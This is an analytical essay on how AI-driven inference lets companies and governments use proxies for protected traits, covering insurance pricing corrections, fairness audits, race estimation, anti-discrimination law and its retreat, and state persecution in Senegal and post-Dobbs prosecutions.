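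The law now forbids the insurer from using the trait, so the insurer refits its model without it. Among customers with the factor, 80% have the trait, so the average cost in this group is 100 + 10 + 80% of 50 = 150. Among customers without the factor, 20% have the trait, so the average cost is 100 + 20% of 50 = 110. The factor's weight has risen from 10 to 40, and the extra 30 comes from the trait. People with the trait now pay 142 on average and everyone else pays 118, a gap of 24.

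Without the ban the gap would have been 56, so the ban narrowed it. The ban narrows the gap less when the factor predicts the trait more accurately.

| Factor present in people with the trait / without it | Factor's weight after the insurer drops the trait | Price gap between the groups | Gap if the insurer used the trait openly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 40% | 20 | 4 | 52 |
| 80% / 20% | 40 | 24 | 56 |
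| 95% / 5% | 55 | 49.5 | 59 |
| 100% / 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A type of car might belong near the top of this table. An AI model that combines hundreds of weak clues into one score produces a factor nearer the bottom, where banning use of the trait changes little. At 95%, the insurer fully complies with the law and still charges most of the difference.

### Sex and insurance prices in Europe

The EU has tried removing a trait, sex, from insurance pricing on a large scale. On 1 March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. Insurers had until 21 December 2012 to stop using sex to price new contracts. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives gender as its example of information that European law bars from insurance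 pricing, and adds that complex models often infer such traits implicitly while fitting the data.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers keep using factors that correlate with sex if each is a true risk factor in its own right. Engine size was acceptable, for instance, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. The factor in the worked example would pass because it does add 10 to costs, but the standard would not stop its weight from rising to 40.

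Something like this may have happened in British car insurance. The economist Stephen McDonald compared quotes from before and after the change and found signs that, for young drivers, mostly male occupations had become more expensive relative to mostly female ones, as one would expect if occupation had partly replaced sex in setting prices. According to press reports a few years later, men also paid more than women on average, by a wider margin than before the ruling. The press evidence is weak, because men and women differ in the cars they drive, their mileage and their driving convictions, and insurers may lawfully base prices on all of these.

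### Fitting the trait, then averaging it out

Economists have a way to keep a factor's own weight and remove the part it borrows. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that, oddly, starts by giving the model the forbidden trait:

1. Fit the model with the trait included. In the example, the model gives the trait its proper weight of 50, so the factor's weight stays at 10.
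2. Price every customer as if they had the average value of the trait. Half of the customers have it, so everyone pays 25 for it.

The price is then 125 for people without the factor and 135 for people with it. The gap between the groups falls from 24 to 6, and the remaining gap reflects only the factor's own effect on costs.

| Customer | Share of customers | Expected cost | Price if the insurer drops the trait | Price if it averages the trait out |
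| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trait and factor | 40% | 160 | 150 | 135 |
| Trait only | 10% | 150 | 110 | 125 |
| Factor only | 10% | 110 | 150 | 135 |
| Neither | 40% | 100 | 110 | 125 |

All three money columns average 130, so the insurer breaks even with or without the correction. The correction lowers the price by 15 for everyone with the factor, including people without the trait, who were paying 150 for a risk of 110.

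Averaging the trait out makes prices somewhat less accurate, raising the typical error (the root mean square) from 20, when the insurer only drops the trait, to 25. If the insurer dropped both the trait and the factor and charged everyone 130, the error would be about 28. Pope and Sydnor make this comparison in general terms and recommend their method as more accurate than an outright ban on contentious variables.

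More complicated models need a more general version:

**price = the sum, over each value of the trait, of (predicted cost at that value × the weight given to that value)**

The natural weights are the shares of customers with each value, as in the example. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that an insurer may justifiably choose other weights, for instance to make total premiums match total costs.

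The method fails when the factor matches the trait perfectly, so that everyone with the trait has the factor and nobody else does. We can then tell from the data only that these people cost 60 more. A weight of 50 on the trait and 10 on the factor fits exactly as well as zero on the trait and 60 on the factor. Averaging out the trait leaves a price gap of 10 with the first weights and 60 with the second, and no amount of data can determine which is right.

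A near-perfect match between the factor and the trait causes a milder version of the same problem, because only the mismatched customers help to separate the two effects. If 99% of people with the trait and 1% of everyone else had the factor, the insurer would need about 16 times as many customers to measure the factor's own weight as precisely as it could at 80% and 20%. A flexible machine-learning model that receives the trait alongside thousands of facts that already reveal it may also hardly use the trait, and averaging it out then removes little. The correction therefore works best with moderately good proxies and becomes unreliable as inference improves.

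Competition is another problem. At the corrected prices, the insurer loses 15 on the average customer with the factor and makes 15 on the average customer without it. A rival that ignored the correction could offer customers without the factor a price just above 110 and win all of them. A regulator would have to impose the method on every insurer, or pair it with payments between insurers like those in health insurance.

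Prince and Schwarcz call the method promising but list several objections. A firm has to collect the trait that the law protects, and once it learns how strongly the trait predicts cost, it may be tempted to use that trait. A law requiring the method could also face a constitutional challenge, since it would make companies process people's race in order to ignore it. Regulators may lack the expertise to check the work. Prince and Schwarcz also cite a warning from Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho that the method may be unsuitable when the outcome reflects bias. For example, if prejudiced supervisors wrote the performance ratings that a hiring model learns to predict, even a perfect correction for proxies would leave some of their prejudice in the remaining factors.

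### Lists, more data, disclosure and causes

Prince and Schwarcz's other four remedies do not require anyone to build a corrected model.

A law can list the factors a company may use and forbid all others, which reverses the usual rule. The Affordable Care Act does this for health insurance prices, and California's Proposition 103 does it for car insurance, allowing driving record, mileage, years of driving experience and any other factor the insurance commissioner approves as substantially related to the risk of loss. Such a list remains effective as AI improves, because a company limited to a few facts gains little from a better model. But a listed factor can still be a proxy. California later added marital status, which insurance regulators had treated as a proxy for sexual orientation during the AIDS crisis. Prince and Schwarcz also doubt that legislators would accept lists for lending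 or hiring, and they note that both examples come from insurance that people had to buy, which limited adverse selection.

Giving a model more data helps when the trait is a stand-in for something measurable. Strahilevitz made the same argument for publishing criminal records. It backfires when the trait has its own predictive power, because the extra data mostly improve the proxy and move the company down the table. The extra data also reduce everyone's privacy somewhat.

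Disclosure means making companies report how protected groups fare. Prince and Schwarcz compare two large employers, one of which pays for its workers' health insurance while the other sends them to buy their own. If the first hired far fewer people who had once taken a genetic test than the second did, that would strongly suggest its model was screening out genetic risk. American mortgage lenders already report the race, gender and income of applicants, and researchers have used these reports to find redlining. Disclosure reveals a disparate impact without proving its cause, but it can prompt a regulator to investigate. Disclosure is harder to arrange for genetic results, which people may not want to give to anyone.

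The last remedy would require a company to give a plausible causal explanation for the factors its model relies on most. New York's financial regulator adopted a version for life insurers in 2019. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, an insurer that scores applicants' photographs could justify using stained teeth, a sign of smoking, but not a hairstyle. A variable can have a causal link to the outcome and still act as a proxy, although Prince and Schwarcz say it cannot. The factor in the worked example causes 10 of cost but also picks up 30 from the trait. A causal explanation can justify including a factor, but someone has to check its weight separately. Such explanations are also easy to produce, since a company could ask an AI model to write one for nearly any variable.

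### Auditing prices from outside

An auditor can check the weight by fitting a model without the trait, fitting it again with the trait, and measuring how much the suspected proxy's weight changes. In the example, it falls from 40 to 10, a change of 75%. Huang and Hooker (2026) turn this into a formal test in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They flag a factor if the change is statistically significant and larger than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

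They found that auditors had been calculating the uncertainty wrongly. Ordinary formulas assume some randomness in the data, but a pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same customer. Both versions of the model also describe the same prices, so their errors largely cancel in the comparison. Treating the two as independent makes the shift look more uncertain than it is, so auditors miss proxies.

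Huang and Hooker applied the correction to quotes that the news organization ProPublica had gathered in 2017 from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record, in 923 zip codes. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers. The corrected formula found a significant shift at all 34, and 16 of them also passed the 10% threshold. One passage of the paper, however, gives 17 as the number that became significant.

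Huang and Hooker ran a second test, conditional demographic parity, which compares prices between groups after allowing for legitimate risk factors. All 34 insurers failed. Drivers in mostly minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 more a year than drivers in white ones with comparable risk. The industry disputes the measure of risk, which is a state average rather than each insurer's own claims. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration. The data describe neighborhoods, so they can't show how any company treats individuals.

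The test for shifting weights can miss a proxy when the auditor runs it on prices. In the worked example, the insurer's price is exactly 110 plus 40 for the factor. Adding the trait to a model of those prices doesn't improve the fit, so the factor's weight stays at 40 and the insurer passes. The auditor can detect the proxy only by modeling customers' costs, which outsiders usually can't see. Huang and Hooker's protocol lets the auditor choose which figure to model, and a regulator with the power to demand claims data should use that power to model costs.

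The parity test depends just as heavily on a judgment about which factors are legitimate. In the example, the price gap disappears after adjustment if the regulator accepts the factor as legitimate, and is 24 if not. A list of legitimate factors therefore determines much of the result before anyone collects a quote.

Huang and Hooker would also stop companies from passing a test just because the sample is small. A company passes a conventional test unless the data prove a gap, which is harder to do with a small sample. Under their rule, a company passes only if the data show that the gap is within a set tolerance. If the data can't show whether it is, the verdict is "insufficient information" and the auditor collects more.

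### Estimating race for an audit

All of these tests need to know who has the trait, and companies often don't. American lenders, for example, generally may not ask for an applicant's race except on mortgages. Auditors therefore infer it, usually from surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

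**probability of a race, given surname and area = (share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race living in that area) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races**

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A person with that surname lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that the person is Black is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. A later version of the method also multiplies each group's term by the share of that group with the person's first name.

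An auditor who infers the race of people who did not disclose it, using data they gave for another purpose, is making the kind of sensitive inference that blocking aims to prevent. But a rule that stopped everyone from inferring race would keep regulators from detecting many of the disparities that a ban on using race is meant to prevent. US regulators relied on estimates of borrowers' race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics in Congress called the estimates junk science.

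The estimates have serious errors. Xin and colleagues tested the version with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Of the people it labeled Black, 74% were Black, but it identified only 65% of the Black voters and labeled most of the rest white. Putting people in the wrong group makes a real gap look smaller. In their data, Black voters faced car insurance premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did, based on averages for their zip code, age and sex. The misclassification alone would have cut the measured gap to $1.71.

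Using estimated race, Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42, which is larger than the true one. The estimation method tends to assign people to the majority race of their area, so it is more likely to miss a Black resident of a mostly white zip code. Because prices also vary by zip code, an audit with estimated race can make a fair company look discriminatory or an unfair one look fair. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such an audit as a diagnostic tool. They prefer that trusted third parties hold people's stated race and run the comparison without giving that data to the insurer. This allows the audit while limiting who can make the inference.

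The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnicity and health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why they were needed and delete them after correcting the bias. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 were designed to extend the permission to other AI systems and to the companies that use them. The rule against sharing protects people, but it also seems to leave most of the testing to the company suspected of discrimination.

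### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

Disparate impact law seems to suit proxies well, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The US Supreme Court held in 1971 that a neutral employment practice can violate the Civil Rights Act if it disproportionately affects a protected group and is not demonstrably related to job performance. Once a worker shows the disparity, the employer must justify the practice as a business necessity. The worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well.

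Prince and Schwarcz think the disparate impact test doesn't work against AI. A model uses a proxy because it predicts something the company legitimately wants to know, so the company can nearly always show a business reason. They see no obvious way for the claimant to offer an alternative that predicts as well. Also, neither the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act nor state insurance law allows disparate impact claims.

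They may be too pessimistic about alternatives, because a model with the trait averaged out is an alternative. In the worked example, it cuts the gap from 24 to 6 and raises the typical error from 20 to 25. It is unclear whether a court would call that good enough. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that legislators could gradually set caps on how strongly a variable may act as a proxy. The article would leave claimants to find the better alternative, as long as they can get the data to test one.

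The federal government has stopped using the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to enforce disparate impact rules. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for recipients of federal money. *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department repealed its own regulation on 10 June 2026. A day earlier, the Justice Department had declared the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact wrong, saying it looked only at outcomes and ignored the employer's intent.

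Critics of the doctrine argue that the threat of lawsuits keeps businesses from choosing on merit, and that a difference in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination. The worked example gives them some support, since the remaining gap of 6 comes from a real difference in cost. But a rule against only intentional discrimination wouldn't cover the 18 that came from the proxy.

Workers can still sue for disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they have lost the agency that could investigate for them, which matters more when an applicant can't see the model that rejected her.

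### Mobley v. Workday

The main private test case is against Workday, whose software recommends job applicants to employers. Derek Mobley alleges that the software had a disparate impact on applicants by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, but the federal court in Northern California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge relied heavily on the extent of the software's role in rejecting and advancing candidates. If the agent theory survives, applicants could challenge one vendor instead of hundreds of employers.

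Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI in hiring that it later deleted. In May 2025 the court let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the group probably numbers in the millions.

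Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had agreed, but the California court had rejected the argument in 2017. The judge again sided with the applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, two weeks after declining to remove the claims under California law. These rulings settle who may sue and on what theory, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

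Mobley's case has an advantage over an outside audit because claimants who get past the early stages can demand documents and data, perhaps including the costs and outcomes needed for a proxy test. It took Mobley more than two years to get that far.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado has gone further than other US states in trying to make companies test for proxies before anyone sues. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or several other traits. According to JD Supra, insurers must have a governance framework that includes testing for such discrimination. The requirement first applied to life insurers, and InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended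 it to car and health insurers from October 2025.

Colorado has not adopted a rule on how to test. Its Division of Insurance drafted one for life insurers in 2023, *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, with sections on estimating race and ethnicity, testing approvals and premiums, and testing individual variables. Huang and Hooker took their two criteria partly from that draft, including a 5% tolerance for price gaps. On 10 June 2026, the state reissued a bulletin that excuses insurers from describing their quantitative tests in annual reports until it adopts testing rules, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. An insurer must therefore test, but it can choose a method as weak as the formula that flagged none of the 34 companies in Illinois, and it need not report the result.

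Colorado's broader AI law, the 2024 Colorado AI Act, would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law removes that duty. It covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people, requires documentation and disclosure, and gives consumers certain rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

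Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first. A separate section covers civil liability for unlawful discrimination, so a rejected applicant may still have a claim under existing discrimination law. She may learn from the disclosures that an automated tool influenced the decision, but she would not learn whether a factor in the tool served as a proxy for her pregnancy. She could find that out only from a test that the state no longer requires the company to run.

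## Harms from people and governments outside these laws

Discrimination law influences companies because they have licenses, customers and money to lose. A man hunting for his former girlfriend's address has less of this to lose, and a government that jails people for their sexual orientation breaks none of its own laws. In the payoff model, the expected penalty is often small for the man and zero for the government. Regulators also cannot use payments to offset what the man or the government gains, such as control over another person or popularity with voters.

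### Stalking, blackmail and outing

In 1999 Liam Youens paid an internet information broker called Docusearch for the workplace address of Amy Boyer, a New Hampshire woman he had fixated on for years. He shot her as she left work, then killed himself. The state's supreme court held in 2003 that people who sell such information owe a duty of reasonable care to the person it concerns, because stalking is a foreseeable result. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter a man who plans to die, so the law may do more by targeting suppliers, who do weigh the risk of a lawsuit. This approach is less effective when a stalker can run a downloaded AI model instead of using a supplier.

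Commercial app data can be used to infer a trait, as in the case of Jeffrey Burrill, a senior Catholic official in the United States. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, linked such data to his phone and reported that he had used the gay dating app Grindr and visited gay bars. He resigned. The Washington Post later reported that a group of Denver Catholics had spent at least $4 million on dating-app data to identify priests who used the apps. The group's aim was religious, so no fine on profits or compensation scheme would have discouraged it. But it depended on apps passing data to the advertising industry, which a limit on collection or sale could have stopped.

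Few private individuals have $4 million, but a dossier now costs about $100. Individual cases like these can't show how common such misuse is.

Criminal law is better suited to blackmail than to secret screening by an insurer, because a blackmailer has to contact the victim and make a demand. But the victim must be able to go to the police. In GAY45's *Uganda and Senegal*, a Ugandan activist says criminals exploit the country's anti-gay law because they are confident their victims are too frightened to seek help. Decriminalizing the trait would therefore make the law against blackmail more effective, and more tolerant attitudes would weaken the threat itself.

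Outing within a family may involve no demand and no crime. A parent who infers a son's sexual orientation from a shared computer can throw him out of the house. Privacy advocates quoted in StateScoop's *AI-driven data inferencing is outpacing state privacy protections, watchdogs warn* want people to be able to sue over disclosures that lead to wrongful outing, stalking or discrimination. Such lawsuits might deter a data broker, but few teenagers will sue their parents. Keeping the revealing data off the shared device probably protects these teenagers better than any legal remedy.

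### States that punish the trait

ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organizations, counts 65 UN member states that criminalize consensual same-sex acts. Senegal has done so since 1965, but AM 920 The Answer's *As Senegal cracks down on homosexuality, gay people say they suffer* reports that the authorities used to enforce the law only sporadically. Human Rights Watch's *Senegal* (2026) reports that Bassirou Diomaye Faye, now president, and his ally Ousmane Sonko promised tougher laws during the 2024 election campaign. Arrests multiplied in February 2026, and on 11 March parliament doubled the maximum prison term to ten years and made "promotion" of homosexuality a crime.

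A Senegalese rights group counted at least 212 arrests between February and July. The chronology in HIV Justice Network's *Senegal* puts the number above 300, and Human Rights Watch could not verify the total. Security officials have said they identified suspects from seized phones, third-party accusations and raids on private premises. A seized phone also exposes its owner's contacts. In Human Rights Watch's *Senegal Arrests 12 Men Using Punitive Anti-LGBT Laws*, an activist said health workers feared that police would find their details on the detained men's devices.

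None of this required AI, since an officer can read a message thread. But a model could read years of messages from thousands of phones and flag people who had never mentioned their orientation. People it flagged wrongly would also risk arrest, and the police would have little reason to care about these errors if a forced confession or a medical test could follow.

The American evidence on pregnancy is easy to overstate because few of the prosecutions were about abortion. Walker (2026), in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs*, reports that Pregnancy Justice, an advocacy group, counted at least 902 prosecutions in the three years after June 2022, when the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. Of the 955 charges, 876 alleged child neglect, endangerment or abuse, and nine in ten cases came from South Carolina, Oklahoma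 and Alabama. Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), which covers the first two years, found abortion allegations in only nine of 412 cases. Bach (2026), a legal scholar working on the same research, adds that prosecutors have brought pregnancy-related cases for decades, with more than 2,200 documented since 1973.

Most of these cases also did not begin with an algorithm. Pregnancy Justice reports that supporting information came from a medical setting in 264 of them. Digital records have mattered more as evidence against people already under suspicion. In Nebraska, police investigated a mother and her 17-year-old daughter over the burial of what the two had called a stillbirth. Los Angeles Times' *Nebraska mother sentenced to 2 years in prison for giving abortion pills* (2023) reports that a tip started the investigation. According to WHYY's *Nebraska cops used Facebook messages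 to investigate an alleged illegal abortion*, the authorities obtained the pair's private messages with a warrant and concluded that the pregnancy had ended in an abortion. The abortion took place in April 2022, before *Dobbs*, and violated the state's existing ban on abortions after 20 weeks.

A 2025 case in Johnson County, Texas, shows how a private grudge and police surveillance can combine. The digital rights group EFF obtained the records. A man reported his partner's abortion to the sheriff more than two weeks after it happened and handed over photographs and the envelope the pills had come in. Deputies searched a national network of license-plate cameras for her car, giving the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The wider search covered 83,345 cameras and a month of data. The sheriff and the camera company, Flock Safety, said this was a check on a missing woman's welfare,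 but the lead detective described a death investigation in an affidavit.

Prosecutors told the deputies that Texas law did not allow charges against her. When she came to the sheriff's office a week later to report that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head, the deputies first questioned her about the abortion and read her text messages. The authorities later charged her partner over the assault.

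### What can restrain a prosecution

The exemption in Texas law protected this woman from prosecution but did not stop deputies from tracking her or reading her messages. Shield laws, which forbid helping other states investigate care that is legal at home, did not stop them either. The search included cameras in Illinois and Washington, which both protect abortion access, and EFF thinks it may have broken their laws. Investigators outside the sheriff's office found out only because the search log recorded the reason, and a more careful officer could have typed something vague.

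Warrant requirements can prevent broad searches for unknown suspects. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case, which covered every phone near a robbery, was reasonable. Warrant requirements do much less to protect someone police already suspect of a crime, and the Nebraska police had a warrant. A rule that barred private messages as evidence of an abortion would have helped the family, but a legislature that wants to punish abortion has no reason to pass it.

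Asylum lowers the payoff of an inference by moving the person beyond the state's reach. In a 2013 case that included a Senegalese applicant, the EU Court of Justice held that a law against homosexual acts is not persecution in itself, but that a prison sentence the state actually applies is. Senegal's arrests should therefore strengthen Senegalese applicants' claims. Seneweb reports that a Paris association received 18 requests in a few days for help leaving Senegal, mostly from people thinking of neighboring Gambia, which also punishes same-sex acts. Concealment can make asylum harder to get, because someone who has kept every trace of their orientation off their phone may have little to show an asylum officer.

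Changing attitudes and laws have done the most to protect people. According to Erasing 76 Crimes' *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations* (2026), the number of countries with laws against gay sex fell from more than 90 in the early 2000s to 63. People in the countries that repealed these laws no longer face arrest for gay sex, however accurately AI can infer their sexuality. But the gain is not secure, since Burkina Faso and Mali adopted such laws in 2025 and Niger did in June 2026.

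### Security agencies

Intelligence agencies often escape rules that bind companies and even police. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so its biometric ban does not bind intelligence services using AI only for that purpose. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, finds that British governments have also kept exempting intelligence agencies from many rules on AI. The campaign group thinks the agencies can probably use AI to analyze sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. It relies on leaks, procurement requests and public statements, which are better evidence of the agencies' interests than of how well their tools work.

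A government agency gains a chance of catching an attacker and bears little of the harm from a false alarm. If one in 10,000 foreign students supported a violent group, a classifier that caught 99% of supporters and wrongly flagged 1% of other students would flag about 100 innocent students for each real supporter. An insurer that makes such a mistake loses a customer's premium, but the agency loses nothing unless someone can challenge it. Privacy International notes that the United States reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review student visa holders' social media in an effort called "Catch and Revoke".

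Outsiders therefore have to provide the deterrent, for instance judges who must approve searches in advance, inspectors who can read the logs, and hearings where the person can see the evidence. Hearings are especially useful against wrong inferences, since the person concerned is often the only one who can correct them. Governments can also avoid the warrant process by buying data. StateScoop reports that the US Department of Homeland Security obtained airline data through a broker, and advocates want to require agencies to get a warrant before buying location data or other data sets in bulk.

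Reform is possible, as Congress showed in 2015 when it ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An official oversight board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But the public learned the scale of the program only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013. If better inference made a future program useful, its opponents could also lose their best argument.

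### When a government raises the payoff

A state can reward the use of a sensitive inference as well as penalize it. A 2021 Texas law lets almost anyone sue a person who performs or assists an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, though not the patient, and collect at least $10,000 if they win. Leaving aside legal costs, someone who could infer such cases for $1 per person screened would at least break even if one in 10,000 people screened led to a successful suit. At $50 per person, one in 200 would have to.

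Legal protection can also come and go while the facts about a person stay known. JCPC's *Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others (Respondents) v Jason Jones* (2026) traces a gay man's challenge to his country's ban on sex between men. A judge struck the ban down in 2018, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2025. A man who had come out to his colleagues in 2019 could not then withdraw the information. ABC News' *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime* (2026) reports that the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court, struck the ban down again in November.

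Protection sometimes lapses even when the statute stays the same, as when the US government stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. Officials' promises are even weaker protection. In 2022, the district attorney in Durham, North Carolina, pledged not to use her office's resources to criminalize personal medical decisions. *Body of Evidence* (Blythe, 2026) reports that a recent attempt to prosecute Durham teenagers has left advocates worried that fear of arrest will delay care.

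A future government cannot obtain data that nobody recorded. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used the registers to find Jews, and about three quarters of Dutch Jews died, a larger share than in Belgium or France. Historians also attribute the higher death rate to other factors, including the type of occupation and the lack of escape routes, so it is unknown how many more people would have survived without the registers. But a Dutch law against religious discrimination could not have restrained the occupiers.

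Google's location history is a recent example. Even Keel News (2026) reports that Google told the Supreme Court it had objected to more than 3,000 warrants for data on phones near a given place, and that it could no longer answer such warrants because it now stores the history on users' own devices. This protection works against any police force, whatever the courts later decide.

One objection is that a hostile government can repeal limits on collection as easily as a ban on use. It can order companies to start keeping records, buy data from brokers and seize people's phones. The arrests in Senegal support this objection, because the evidence was on the phones themselves. Storing data on customers' phones instead of a company's servers forces the police to seize devices one at a time, but it does not hide the data from an officer holding the phone. A government may also use the remaining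 records to infer what is missing.

Repealing a ban on use exposes everything already on file, while repealing a limit on collection affects only records made after the repeal. The government must then wait for new records to accumulate, and people who know about the change can be more careful. The length of that delay depends on the data. A plate-camera network that deleted its records after a day could not have given Johnson County a month of a woman's movements. Deleting them would have had little downside, since most stolen-car alerts are useful only right away. An HIV clinic cannot delete its patients' records so readily. It can limit who sees them and keep them separate from other systems, but its patients still depend on the law for protection.

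Limits on collection are therefore most valuable for data that soon lose their legitimate use, such as locations, searches and messages. These limits have less advantage over a ban on use if a broker or another company keeps a copy of the data.

### Exposure and self-censorship

Publishing sensitive information can harm people without any decision by an employer, a court or an agency. Reuters' *HIV patients in Senegal skip treatment, fearing arrest amid anti-LGBTQ crackdown* (2026) reports that Senegalese media published the full names and HIV statuses of some of the people arrested. In August an investigating judge dismissed charges against 28 of 99 men in one case. Erasing 76 Crimes' *People accused of homosexuality—who are later released—are being destroyed by the media* (2026) reports that many of those released have resumed their normal lives, which suggests that exposure need not ruin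 someone permanently. But the article relies on one pseudonymous observer who follows the men on social media, where people who have gone into hiding or left the country would be harder to see.

Expecting to be observed can itself harm people. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) recounts the reasoning of Germany's Constitutional Court that people who are unsure whether "deviant behaviour is noted down and stored permanently" will try not to attract attention. On this view, a secret inference that nobody uses can still change how people live if they suspect that someone might be making it.

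There is reasonable evidence that people censor themselves when they know about surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) describes research showing that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell significantly as soon as the Snowden documents became public in June 2013. People had learned about the surveillance, but the law had not changed. The traffic data is stronger evidence than a survey because it records what people did, though other news that month could have affected what they read. The same paper cites a study in which personal legal threats and certainty of government surveillance caused more self-censorship than the existence of a relevant statute.

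Senegal fits that pattern, and the stakes there are higher. Visits to 22 HIV treatment centers fell 25.6%, from 2,425 in January 2026 to 1,803 in February. February is three days shorter, so the fall per day was closer to 18%, and officials collected the figures at the very end of the month, so some visits may be missing. But the national AIDS council also interviewed more than 50 men who have sex with men, who said they were avoiding the centers for fear of denunciation, arrest or harassment. The drop came after the arrests began and before parliament toughened the law.

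People may also censor themselves when they doubt that anyone will punish them. *The Chilling Effect* studied American scientists whose research on sexual behavior had become politically controversial. It found that 71% agreed the episode had created a chilling effect, although only 34% thought their own chances of federal funding had fallen. The study attributes the gap partly to self-censorship. Many scientists altered or omitted parts of their work, and some went silent, because they believed this would protect their funding. Counting only rejected grants would therefore have missed most of the effect.

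*It's Always in the Back of My Mind*, a study of Americans' health data after *Dobbs*, surveyed 42 people while recruiting for interviews. Seven had changed how they searched, and six had changed what or how they posted. The sample is far too small to estimate a national rate, but the interviews help explain why most people did not change their habits. Some users of period-tracking apps called the danger hypothetical and wanted to see a prosecution based on such data before they changed anything, by which time the app could hold years of their records.

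Cheaper inference may make self-censorship more common and less effective. In the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, better surveillance leads to more self-censorship even if the penalties stay the same. People who fear an AI model rather than a human reader must consider their contacts, places and purchases as well as their words, and most people are poor judges of what that information reveals. Some will avoid activities unrelated to the trait they are hiding. Avoidance may also fail to protect them, since a patient who stays away from a clinic may still appear in the contact list of someone who went.
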